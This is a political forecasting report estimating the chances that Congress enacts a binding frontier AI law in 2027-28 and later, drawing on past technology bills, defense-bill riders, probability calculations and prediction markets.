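TikTok responded with a notice urging its users to call Congress. The calls flooded House offices and seem to have hardened opinion against the company. On March 7 the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50–0, and six days later the House passed it 352–65. Trump, who was then running for president, had publicly opposed a ban, but 197 House Republicans voted for the bill.

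The bill slowed down in the Senate, where Cantwell wanted changes that would help it survive in court. A month later, as Speaker Mike Johnson prepared to bring up aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, he added a revised TikTok bill to the package, with a deadline of nine months and a possible three-month extension. The longer deadline persuaded Cantwell to support the bill. The Senate voted on the whole package at once, so a senator who disliked the TikTok provisions could reject them only by rejecting the aid. President Biden signed the package on April 24.

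The foreign aid package got the bill past the Senate committee, but the bill had already won far more than two-thirds of the House on its own, and Biden had said he would sign it. Its sponsors also needed a package that the president badly wanted. A frontier AI bill in 2027 would need a package that Trump wants, such as one with money for defense.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump took office three days later and told the Justice Department not to enforce it, then extended the pause until investors completed a deal for TikTok's American business in January 2026. A large majority and a fixed deadline were not enough to make an unwilling president enforce the law on time.

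### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has had wider support than most bills that become law. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in 2022. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and depression.

In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) 91–3, in a package with a bill to update the 1998 children's privacy law. The House never voted on it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said it might lead to violations of free speech, and civil liberties groups feared that platforms would remove legitimate material to avoid fines. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced KOSA again in May 2025, this time with the support of both Senate party leaders, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids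 Online Safety Act* (2025).

House Republicans rewrote the bill at least three times in two years and dropped the duty of care, according to The Washington Times (2026). Their version became part of a larger bill, the KIDS Act, which requires only "reasonable policies" from platforms on certain harms. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the larger bill on a party-line vote in March 2026. It gained Democratic votes after Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair, agreed with Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, to add privacy protections and let states pass stricter laws. On June 29 the House passed the revised bill 267–117 under the fast procedure, 11 votes above the required two-thirds.

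Guthrie's concession on state law matters for frontier AI because the same committee has the FRONTIER Act. The concession shows that House Republicans will sometimes accept a federal floor. But some senators doubted that the House language set a real floor. Cantwell argued that it would have blocked landmark lawsuits against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

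The White House complicated talks on a popular children's online safety bill by seeking preemption of state AI laws in return for its support. Attaching preemption gave the bill new opponents. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that White House factions disagreed about how broad the preemption should be, and that children's safety groups disliked the trade.

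The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Blackburn called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate could not accept it. The two sides had moved closer on other points, according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. For example, House members had agreed that a platform should be responsible for users it ought to know are children, even if those users lied about their age.

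Time was also short. Even a bill with 91 votes can take days of Senate floor time if one member objects to passing it quickly. Blumenthal asked for unanimous consent shortly before the fall recess, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported in October that members of each chamber still refused to compromise on the duty of care. Both versions will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless the chambers agree before then.

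Party control explains little of this failure. Congress has considered KOSA under unified Democratic, divided and unified Republican government, and the main obstacle since 2024 has been House Republican leaders. They lose control of the House floor in January, which improves KOSA's chances and perhaps those of an AI bill with a similar duty of care, such as the Senate draft. But critics of KOSA have shown how hard it is to define what counts as reasonable under such a duty.

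### Why counts of AI bills say little

Members of the 118th Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills, and none became law as a freestanding act. The clearest success in the 119th is the Take It Down Act, if a law partly about deepfakes counts as an AI law. The 119th has no final bill count yet, but if its members have introduced at least as many AI bills as the 118th did, one law has passed out of 300 or more bills across the two Congresses, a rate of at most about 0.3%.

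This rate is a poor guide to the odds of a bill that congressional leaders want to pass. Members introduce many bills to state a position or please a constituency, and do little to advance them. They also often introduce the same proposal as separate bills in the House and Senate, so when it becomes law, one bill counts as enacted and the other as failed.

Bills that pass as part of other bills also appear as failures in enactment statistics. The KIDS Act combined 12 bills, at most one of which could be counted as enacted. The original TikTok bill and the original children's privacy bill of 1998 never became law under their own numbers, although Congress enacted their contents. The 49% success rate that Curry and Lee found for majority parties' priorities is a better starting point for estimating the odds of a frontier AI law.

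### The must-pass route

A must-pass bill is one that Congress passes almost every year or cannot let fail. The most useful one for AI legislation is the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

The armed services committees of the House and Senate each write their own version of the annual defense authorization bill, and members of either committee can add provisions at that stage. Other members can offer amendments on the floor, but in the House the Rules Committee decides which ones get a vote, and in the Senate a single objection can often keep an amendment from coming up. Senior members of the two armed services committees then negotiate a final text with party leaders, and each chamber votes on it as a whole.

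If a provision concerns another committee's subject, the negotiators usually ask that committee's chair and senior minority member to approve it. For frontier AI in the Senate, that would be the Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz chairs it now and will probably be its senior Republican in January, so he might be able to keep out a testing requirement without a vote. The speaker and the Senate majority leader can also refuse a provision, and the White House can threaten to veto the bill.

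A provision in the annual defense bill doesn't need to have much to do with defense. The final bill for fiscal year 2026 included death benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The House attached the SAVE America Act, a voting bill, to its version for fiscal year 2027, as Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports. But negotiators have a good reason to remove a provision that could keep the whole bill from passing.

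A defense bill can also carry business regulation. The bill that Congress enacted over Trump's veto in January 2021 contained the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to tell the Treasury who owned them or face penalties. In 2025 Trump's Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

Presidents rarely veto the defense bill because it authorizes military pay and programs that few politicians want to be seen blocking. They have done so six times:

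| Year | President | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Carter | Congress dropped an aircraft carrier |
| 1988 | Reagan | Congress revised the bill |
| 1995 | Clinton | Congress revised the bill |
| 2007 | G. W. Bush | Congress revised one provision |
| 2015 | Obama | Congress revised the bill after a budget deal |
| 2020 | Trump | Congress overrode the veto |

Five of these vetoes came in about 40 years of divided government, or roughly one every eight years. After all but the last, Congress passed a revised bill that the president signed. Attaching an AI provision to the defense bill therefore makes a veto less likely, but it gives the provision little protection if the president objects strongly enough to veto the bill.

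### The chip export amendment

Members of Congress are now trying to use the defense bill to restrict sales of AI chips to China. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators removed it.

Its sponsor, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, returned with a stricter proposal. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that he had added it to the Senate's next defense bill. Two related measures were moving the same way, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The three would do different things:

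- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

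Spying allegations involving Nvidia then gave the measures new momentum, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), published on November 10. The measures still needed the agreement of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He first backed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

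Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to enter the final text. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. The negotiators had also made concessions. Companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier draft would have banned the work. As of December 4, neither chamber had voted on the final bill, so it had not reached Trump for his signature.

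The measures would not count as a binding frontier statute, but they resemble one politically because they would limit a licensing policy that the Trump administration runs. They also have advantages that an AI testing law would lack, since concern about China unites the parties and supporters did not have to settle a fight over state law.

### A rough success rate

The seven successful campaigns had serious bills in 12 Congresses between them. KOSA adds three more, privacy two and the platform competition bill one. Treating each campaign in each Congress as one attempt gives:

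Success rate per Congress = 7 laws ÷ 18 attempts ≈ 39%

Counting each campaign once would give a success rate of seven in ten, which is far too optimistic. The seven laws span three decades, while the failures all date from the past five years, and old bills that failed are easier to forget than old laws.

The result depends on which cases are counted. Three recent attempts, the SECURE Data Act and the two later versions of the platform competition bill, never cleared even a subcommittee. Other bills cleared a Senate committee but did not become law, including the Open App Markets Act (once), the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (twice) and the EARN IT Act on child abuse material (three times). Among the laws that passed, one could exclude the Telecommunications Act, which mostly loosened regulation, and the GENIUS Act, which much of the industry it regulates had asked for.

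| Cases included | Laws | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 7 | 18 | 39% |
| Add the chip measures, if enacted | 8 | 19 | 42% |
| Drop the Telecommunications and GENIUS Acts | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| Add the three attempts that cleared no subcommittee | 7 | 21 | 33% |
| Add those three and the six other failures | 7 | 27 | 26% |
| Add all nine failures and drop the two doubtful laws | 5 | 23 | 22% |

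A thorough search for forgotten bills would probably lower the rate further. Even if the original list were complete, the 95% range from 18 attempts would be roughly 20% to 61%. The true uncertainty is wider because repeated attempts at the same bill are not independent.

Three of the nine attempts on the list under divided government became law, compared with four of nine under unified government. The difference happens to match the reduction of about a quarter that Howell and colleagues' model implies for landmark laws, but one more law under divided government would make the two rates equal.

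These rates apply to bills that have cleared at least a subcommittee. No committee or subcommittee had approved the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026, so it would not yet count as an attempt. However, several AI bills could each become a binding statute, so the chance that at least one passes is higher than the chance for any single bill.

The president's position matters more than either adjustment. The original list contains no clear case of a president who opposed a bill to the end. Clinton came closest, but he signed the Telecommunications Act after Congress changed it. The 39% is therefore best read as the chance of passage for a bill the president would accept. It is somewhat below the 48% passage rate for such bills under divided government in Edwards and colleagues' data.

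## The odds in 2027 and 2028

Congress has about a 27% chance of passing a binding frontier statute in 2027 or 2028. The chance is about 13% for a law that goes beyond disclosure to strength 2 or 3, and about 11% for one that lets officials block or halt a model. All three figures come from multiplying several judgments together, and a reader who disagrees with one of those judgments can substitute another number and recalculate.

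### How the estimate works

A law could get through in two ways. Sponsors could negotiate a freestanding bill that wins at least four Republican senators, or they could put a shorter provision into a must-pass bill, most likely the annual defense bill. For either route:

Chance = P(House passes it) × P(Senate passes it, given that) × [P(signed) + P(vetoed) × P(overridden)]

The period covered ends on January 3, 2029. "Signed" includes a bill that Trump lets become law without his signature, and one he first vetoes but then signs after Congress changes it. "Vetoed" includes a pocket veto.

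Each factor has to be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, because the same things affect all of them. Republican senators are more likely to vote for a bill if the White House has hinted that Trump will sign it, so a bill that reaches his desk is more likely than most to be one he can accept. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that Trump would accept any binding AI law, using 40% in the formula would count his opposition twice, first in the Senate and again at the signing. In the central case below, this would cut the chance for a freestanding bill from 20% to 16%.

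The two routes aren't independent either. Imagine that each has a 40% chance if Trump is open to a deal and no chance if he isn't, and that the odds of his being open are even. Each route then has a 20% chance overall. Treating them as independent gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds, but the right answer is 32%, since in half of all cases both are certain to fail. The estimate therefore asks how likely the must-pass route is if no freestanding bill becomes law:

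Chance of a law = P(freestanding) + [1 − P(freestanding)] × P(must-pass, if no freestanding law)

### The inputs

Every input in the table is a judgment made for this report. Each cell gives a low, central and high value in percent, and the last row gives the results. On the must-pass route, "passes" means the House passes a version containing the duty and the Senate agrees to a final text that keeps it.

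| Input | Any binding statute | Strength 2 or 3 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freestanding: House passes | 55 / 75 / 90 | 40 / 60 / 80 | 30 / 50 / 70 |
| Freestanding: Senate passes | 25 / 45 / 65 | 15 / 35 / 55 | 15 / 35 / 55 |
| Freestanding: Trump signs | 30 / 55 / 75 | 20 / 40 / 60 | 20 / 40 / 60 |
| Freestanding: override after a veto | 3 / 10 / 25 | 3 / 10 / 25 | 3 / 10 / 25 |
| Must-pass: House passes | 35 / 55 / 75 | 25 / 40 / 60 | 20 / 35 / 55 |
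| Must-pass: Senate passes | 8 / 20 / 35 | 5 / 15 / 25 | 5 / 15 / 25 |
| Must-pass: Trump signs | 55 / 75 / 90 | 45 / 65 / 80 | 45 / 65 / 80 |
| Must-pass: override after a veto | 5 / 15 / 30 | 5 / 15 / 30 | 5 / 15 / 30 |
| Chance of a law | 6 / 27 / 60 | 2 / 13 / 40 | 1 / 11 / 36 |

The low and high results assume every input is wrong in the same direction, so they are extremes. A more sensible working range for any binding statute is 15% to 40%.

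**House passage.** Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes, and the leaders who will schedule it seem to want one. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, pointed to Lori Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI, according to Roll Call. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Trahan's office plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models. The central estimate is only 75% because Democrats are divided over whether federal law should override state law, an issue that helped keep a privacy bill off the House floor in 2022.

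The House figure is lower for strength 3. Some Democrats may not want to give Trump's commerce secretary a new power to halt a company's models, given how his administration used export controls against Anthropic.

Four Senate Republicans have sponsored or negotiated proposals close enough to make 60 votes possible, but they don't want the same law. John Thune told reporters in September that his draft with Amy Klobuchar was the "right approach", but wondered whether it would gain support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and probably its next chair, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, so terms that win Ted Cruz's support could lose hers. A frontier AI bill will also have to compete for floor time. Two days after the election, Chuck Schumer named the effect of data centers on electricity bills as one of his priorities for 2027.

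Sponsors are also asking for more than they did in July. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act that would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies and make developers report near misses. The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately. This power is broader than the emergency orders in the July text. Trahan calls the earlier requirements "table stakes", which may be true among Democrats, but the bill is now further from anything Trump has accepted.

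**Trump's signature.** The 55% chance that Trump signs is lower than the 63% of important bills that presidents facing divided government supported in the data from Edwards and colleagues, because Trump is plainly less willing than average on this subject. He has called the warnings about AI a hoax, and Trahan writes that his administration has treated even basic transparency rules as a surrender to China. The estimate is not lower still because it applies only to bills that have already won Republican votes in the Senate, most likely by limiting state laws, and because Democrats will have other things to trade. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that they can now block Trump's nominees and challenge him in spending negotiations.

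The concessions needed to pass a federal ceiling on state AI laws may grow while Congress negotiates. Trahan reports that Illinois already requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers, that California will soon certify evaluators, and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. Stricter state laws would make companies more eager to replace them and Democrats from those states less willing to give them up.

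**Overrides.** The 10% for a freestanding bill is below the 16% override rate since 1969 because most House Republicans have usually sustained Trump's vetoes.

If a testing duty were attached to the must-pass defense bill, the Senate would be the hard step. Negotiators dropped a chip export measure from the bill in 2025, and Cruz might be able to keep out a testing duty. If a freestanding bill has already failed, it may well be because too few Republicans want any such law. A provision that passed Congress would have a good chance of being signed, because presidents rarely veto the defense bill. The central value of 75% allows for Trump being more hostile to AI rules than presidents usually are to a single provision. Congress has overridden one of the six vetoes of defense bills, which is roughly the basis for the 15% chance of an override.

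A strength 3 law is only slightly less likely than a strength 2 law, because Republicans have been more open to emergency powers than to audits, and Trump might prefer a kill switch to regular testing. Most of the 11% comes from the chance of a reporting law with narrow emergency powers attached. A requirement to license every frontier model before release has perhaps a 1% chance.

### The central case in full

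For any binding statute, the freestanding route gives:

0.75 × 0.45 × (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.10) ≈ 0.201

The must-pass route, if that fails, gives:

0.55 × 0.20 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15) ≈ 0.087

Combining them:

0.201 + 0.799 × 0.087 ≈ 0.27

The freestanding bill accounts for about 20 of the 27 points. Veto overrides on both routes together account for less than two. Threatening an override is worthwhile because it may get Trump to negotiate, but a strategy that depends on actually overriding a veto will probably fail.

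### Which input matters most

The next table shows the odds on both routes when one input is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their central values. House passage is a proxy for Democratic agreement on state law, because disagreement over state law is the main thing that could stop a Democratic House from acting.

| Input changed | Chance at the low value | Chance at the high value |
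|---|---|---|
| Trump's willingness to sign | 18% | 34% |
| Republican support in the Senate | 14% | 40% |
| Democratic agreement on state law | 19% | 33% |

The Senate matters most on these figures partly because they change one number at a time. Trump's position also moves Republican senators, so a fairer test changes the Senate inputs and the chance of a signature together. If he announces early in 2027 that he will sign a bill with a federal ceiling, the Senate inputs take their high values, the chance of a signature is 95% on both routes, and the estimate rises to 56%. If he promises a veto and never relents, the Senate inputs take their low values, the chance that he signs is 5% for a freestanding bill and 30% for a must-pass one, and the estimate falls to 4%. No other input changes the estimate nearly as much.

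State law also matters more than it appears to in the table. If Democrats refused any limit on state laws, the House could still pass a bill easily, but Trump would lose his best reason to sign it and several Republicans their best reason to vote for it. With the House inputs unchanged, the Senate inputs cut to 20% and 10%, and the chance of a signature cut to 20% for a freestanding bill and 60% for a must-pass one, the estimate drops to 8%. Democrats who insist on a federal floor may be right that a ceiling is a bad trade, but their position would probably make a law in these two years much less likely.

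### A check against past bills

A forecaster would get the 27% by giving Trump about a 43% chance of eventually accepting a binding law, then taking the weighted average of the 56% case, where he accepts one, and the 4% case, where he doesn't. This makes the estimate easier to compare with the historical record, which also depends heavily on what the president wanted.

Edwards and colleagues' data give bills under divided government a 48% chance if the president accepts them and 6% if not:

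0.43 × 48% + 0.57 × 6% ≈ 24%

The list of earlier technology laws gives lower odds. Its success rate was 39% per Congress, which applies to bills the president would accept. Replacing the 56% with this rate, and keeping the 4% for bills he opposes, gives odds of about 19%. The least favorable version of the list, with a 22% success rate, gives 12%.

Two considerations support a forecast above these figures. The technology list follows one campaign at a time, while any of several AI bills could become binding law, either on its own or as part of the defense bill. Party leaders have also promised to act, and Curry and Lee found that 49% of majority parties' declared priorities became law. One consideration supports a lower forecast: the bills on the technology list had all cleared at least a subcommittee, which the FRONTIER Act has not. A forecaster who gives more weight to the record than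 to Democratic promises could reasonably settle on 20%.

### If there is a serious AI incident

The central inputs already allow for some chance of a serious incident, defined here as one that kills people or shuts down essential services and is publicly blamed on a frontier model. If one happened early enough for Congress to legislate in response, the Senate and signature inputs would probably move toward their high values. With the House inputs unchanged, the estimate would rise to 49%. If the chance of such an incident is one in five, which is little more than a guess, the central estimate of 27% implies a chance of about 22% that a law passes if there is no incident in the two years.

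The adjustment could easily be too large. Trump might respond to an incident with an executive order, since he claimed in September that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. An incident in the autumn of 2028 would also leave Congress only weeks to agree on a bill.

### Prediction markets and forecasting sites

Several markets and forecasting sites have asked related questions. The forecasts here all date from before the midterms, and many cover only 2026.

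The exchange Kalshi offers a contract that pays out "if a bill becomes law regulating AI by Jan 1, 2027". According to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, the law must forbid products that use large language models, limit how companies train them, prevent certain uses or restrict their sale across borders. Kalshi would therefore count limits on use or exports, which would not be a binding frontier statute, but probably wouldn't count a law that required only safety plans and incident reports, which would be one. The contract stood at 32% in March 2026, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and at 17% on June 3. Traders had bought and sold only $31 worth in the previous day.

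Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* has similar rules, which count bans on releasing specific systems and limits on training. It requires that the bill be "signed into federal law", so on a literal reading a law passed over a veto would not count. The price fell from 28% in mid-May to 13% on May 30. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) put total trading at about $99,000 on that later date. In a market that small, the price can halve without much news.

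On Metaculus, where forecasters don't bet money, 820 people gave a combined 21% on July 26 to the question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* in 2026. The play-money site Manifold had the same question at 26% in May. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* requires the measure to introduce "at least one new AI safety requirement" on a private company that develops or deploys AI. That is close to a binding statute, but executive orders and rules that bind only companies using AI also count.

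Another Metaculus question, which covers almost the right period, asks whether "a federal law, regulation, or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models" will take effect before January 20, 2029. The forecast was 35% in August 2025, as shown in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). By November it had fallen to 25%, according to the related questions listed with Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). Regulations and executive orders would not count in this report, and "safety checks" sounds more like testing than disclosure. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 13% for strength 2 or 3. The 12-point gap is plausible for what an administration could do without Congress, although the midterms have since made a statute more likely.

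For the strongest powers, 72 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the US government would have formal veto power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 at 10% in August 2025 (*Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment*, 2025). That is close to the 11% for strength 3, but the Metaculus question closes a year earlier and doesn't require the power to come from a statute.

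The outlier is a Manifold market that in December 2025 gave an 82% chance of a policy by 2028 "requiring safety testing and evaluation for frontier AI models" and mandating independent audits. The market counts any such policy, not only a law, and so few people had traded that its price is very weak evidence.

Two older forecasting questions, like the definition here, did not count the Take It Down Act. One was Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, whose contract fell to one cent. The other, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, asked whether Congress would enact a bill "substantively regulating AI development or restricting its use" before 2026. RAND said that the act did not directly regulate AI systems or their development. Its question explicitly counted a bill enacted over a veto.

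### Analysts who expect a deal and those who expect deadlock

Ed Mills, a policy research manager at the investment bank Raymond James, made the most optimistic prediction soon after the election. "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate," he told Reuters in a story Claims Journal carried on November 6. He gave no number. His best argument is that Democrats don't have to persuade Trump on the merits, because they could put AI rules into a bill that has to pass or wait for a crisis to build support. But he was talking about AI legislation in general, so his prediction could come true through a law on data centers or electricity prices that doesn't bind frontier developers.

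Londoño (2026) makes a narrower case for a deal in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño argues that Democrats who want heavy regulation have a reason to settle for a light-touch law because any bill has to survive a veto. This veto-bargaining argument is consistent with the gap between 27% for any binding statute and 13% for a stronger one. It depends on Democrats preferring a modest law in 2027 to campaigning on the issue in 2028 and writing their own law the next year.

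Trahan argues that Congress should not wait, because the risks will grow before the next election and the next president will inherit whatever Congress builds by then. She also sees an "emerging bipartisan consensus" on catastrophic risk, though as the bill's lead Democratic sponsor she has an interest in saying so. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, by Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick (2026), is more cautious. It expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but says the midterms could bring a federal standard.

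According to the same Reuters story, any AI legislation faces "steep odds" while Trump is president, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Republicans who want to look active on AI can also point to his September accord with AI companies without voting for a bill.

Pessimism about Congress was common before the election, when Republicans controlled it. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year", and Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. The election took away Mike Johnson's power to keep bills off the House floor, but Trump can still veto them, and the argument for deadlock depends mainly on his veto.

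The analysts disagree less than they seem to, because Mills and Londoño describe how a law could pass, while the pessimists describe what Trump wants now. A forecaster has to estimate how likely Trump is to change his mind. His first response to a Democratic AI bill in 2027 will be better evidence of that than anything he said during the campaign.

### What could still pass before January 3, 2027

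The current Congress has about a 1% chance of passing a binding frontier statute, since Democrats have good reason to wait until January. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. The AI-related bill most likely to become law now is the defense bill, which includes limits on chip sales to China. A compromise on children's online safety is also possible but less likely, and neither would count as a binding frontier statute.

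## The odds under a new government in 2029

If Congress passes no binding frontier statute before January 2029, the government that takes office that month has about a 44% chance of enacting one by January 2031. Roughly three-quarters of that chance comes from the scenario in which Democrats win the presidency and keep both chambers. Combined with the 27% chance of a law in 2027–28, this gives about a 59% chance of one by January 2031.

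### How new presidents have started

Voters have elected a new president eleven times since 1960, counting both of Donald Trump's victories. The count excludes Lyndon Johnson, who was already president when he won in 1964.

| President | Took office | Senate seats held by the president's party | Began with both chambers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 1961 | 64 | Yes |
| Nixon | 1969 | 43 | No, neither |
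| Carter | 1977 | 61 | Yes |
| Reagan | 1981 | 53 | No, Senate only |
| G. H. W. Bush | 1989 | 45 | No, neither |
| Clinton | 1993 | 57 | Yes |
| G. W. Bush | 2001 | 50 | Yes, until June 2001 |
| Obama | 2009 | 58 | Yes |
| Trump | 2017 | 52 | Yes |
| Biden | 2021 | 50 | Yes |
| Trump | 2025 | 53 | Yes |

Eight of the eleven began with both chambers, including all six since 1993. The other three were Republicans who faced a Democratic House.

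A Republican who wins in 2028 could easily join them. The party would need to gain 43 to 45 House seats, more than either party has gained in a presidential year since 1948. When Ronald Reagan won in 1980, Republicans gained 12 Senate seats but only 34 in the House. But Kondik (2026), in *The New Shape of the Senate*, counts 59 seats that Democrats appear set to hold in districts Trump won, and Republicans would need about three-quarters of them. Few voters now split their tickets, so a clear Republican presidential win could flip many of those seats.

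A Democratic president would only have to keep what the party already has.

### Is it time for a change?

Political scientists have long noticed that voters tire of a party the longer it holds the White House. Since 1960, the president's party has won six of nine elections after one term in office, but only one of eight after two or more terms. That one win came when George H. W. Bush succeeded Reagan.

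By 2028, Republicans will have held the White House for only one term. Since 1960, parties in that position have won six times, each time with the sitting president as the candidate, but the Constitution bars Trump from running again. Only the Democrats in 2024 defended a single term without their president on the ballot, and Kamala Harris lost. Alan Abramowitz's "time for change" model predicts the presidential vote from the president's approval, economic growth in the spring of the election year, and whether a first-term president is running. A first-term president's candidacy is worth roughly four or five points, which the Republican nominee in 2028 won't get.

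Since 1960, the party in power has won one of the seven presidential elections in which the sitting president wasn't running. That record makes its position look worse than it was, because it won the popular vote in two of the six losses and came within two points in three others. Different candidates or circumstances could easily have reversed several of those losses.

Prediction markets also favored the Democrats after the midterms. On November 4, Polymarket traders gave Jon Ossoff, the Georgia senator, a 24% chance of winning the Democratic nomination and an 18% chance of winning the presidency, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Odds Put Ossoff Ahead in Early 2028 Presidential Field* (2026). These prices imply a 75% chance that he would win the general election if nominated (18 ÷ 24). That figure is probably too high for Democrats in general, since Ossoff was their strongest candidate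 and the prices came from the day after a landslide.

No candidate has a secure lead for either party's nomination. At one point, Polymarket's *Democratic Presidential Nominee 2028* gave Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York a 21% chance, Ossoff 16% and Gavin Newsom, California's governor, 15%. *JD Vance and Marco Rubio Are Both Losing Ground in 2028 Race* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance's odds of winning the Republican nomination fell from about 53% in early September to 44% on October 20, shortly after he acknowledged that he might not run. His odds seem to have fallen further since the midterms. A forum post by Az Joe (2026), *2028 Republican Nominee odds*, copies an average of five betting markets from November 23 that put Vance at 27.5%, Secretary of State Marco Rubio at 22.7% and Ron DeSantis at 14.8%.

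A 65% chance of a Democratic president seems reasonable, with a range of 55% to 75%.

### The Senate seats up in 2028

Thirty-five Senate seats will be on the ballot in 2028. Republicans hold 19 of them and Democrats hold 16. Republicans need a net gain of seven seats to win control, or six if their vice president can break ties.

Democrats are defending only five seats in states Trump carried in 2024: Arizona, Georgia, Nevada, Ohio and Pennsylvania. If Republicans won all five and lost none of their own, they would have 49 seats and would need New Hampshire, which Harris won narrowly, to reach 50. Kondik thinks a Republican comeback probably requires winning back Arizona or Georgia, but Democrats have won four Senate elections in a row in each state.

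Republican leaders don't sound hopeful either. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, said the party might not be able to retake the majority until 2032, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Might Not Win Back Senate Majority Until 2032* (2026). Bernie Moreno, who runs the party's Senate campaign committee, has defined success in 2028 as protecting its 19 incumbents, with Ohio as a personal priority. Party officials sometimes lower expectations on purpose, but the Senate map supports their pessimism.

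Democrats would need four gains and no losses to go from 56 Senate seats to 60 (Stevenson, 2026, *Map shows Democrats' path to 60 Senate seats in 2028*). Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the Democrats' Senate campaign committee in 2026, calls Wisconsin and North Carolina "easy targets". Ron Johnson won the Wisconsin seat by one point in 2022, and Ted Budd won in North Carolina by three (Skinner, 2026, *GOP senate seats most at risk in 2028 after Democrats' blue wave*). The other two gains would have to come from states like Iowa, Kansas, South Carolina, Alaska or Kentucky, and Sherrod Brown would have to hold his seat in Ohio.

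Only one of the last four waves in the House lasted two elections, although Gillibrand argues that waves tend to do so. Democrats gained seats in 2006 and again in 2008, but the winners of 1994, 2010 and 2018 all lost seats two years later. Merica (2026), in *Different sort of 'Dreamers'?*, says talk of 60 Senate seats is probably wishful thinking. The chance of winning that many is likely below 10%, so a Democratic president should expect to need either Republican votes or a change in the Senate's rules.

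### What the candidates have said about frontier AI

Most of the leading Democrats want federal action, and Ossoff has gone furthest. In September he said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", demand legislation from Congress and pursue an international AI treaty, according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026). Inspections backed by the power to order corrections would count as strength 2.

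Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 to speed up a California law on independent oversight and kill switches. He also said Washington "needs to do its job". A day earlier, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, outlined his state's plans but conceded that states can do only so much. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) groups J. B. Pritzker of Illinois with them.

Newsom's record is more mixed than his recent statements suggest. He signed SB 53, but in 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill that the legislature had passed despite strong opposition from industry. As president, he might be most comfortable with a federal version of SB 53, which would be strength 1. As former governors, he and Pritzker may resist overriding state laws they helped create, but they could accept it more easily if the federal law copied those laws.

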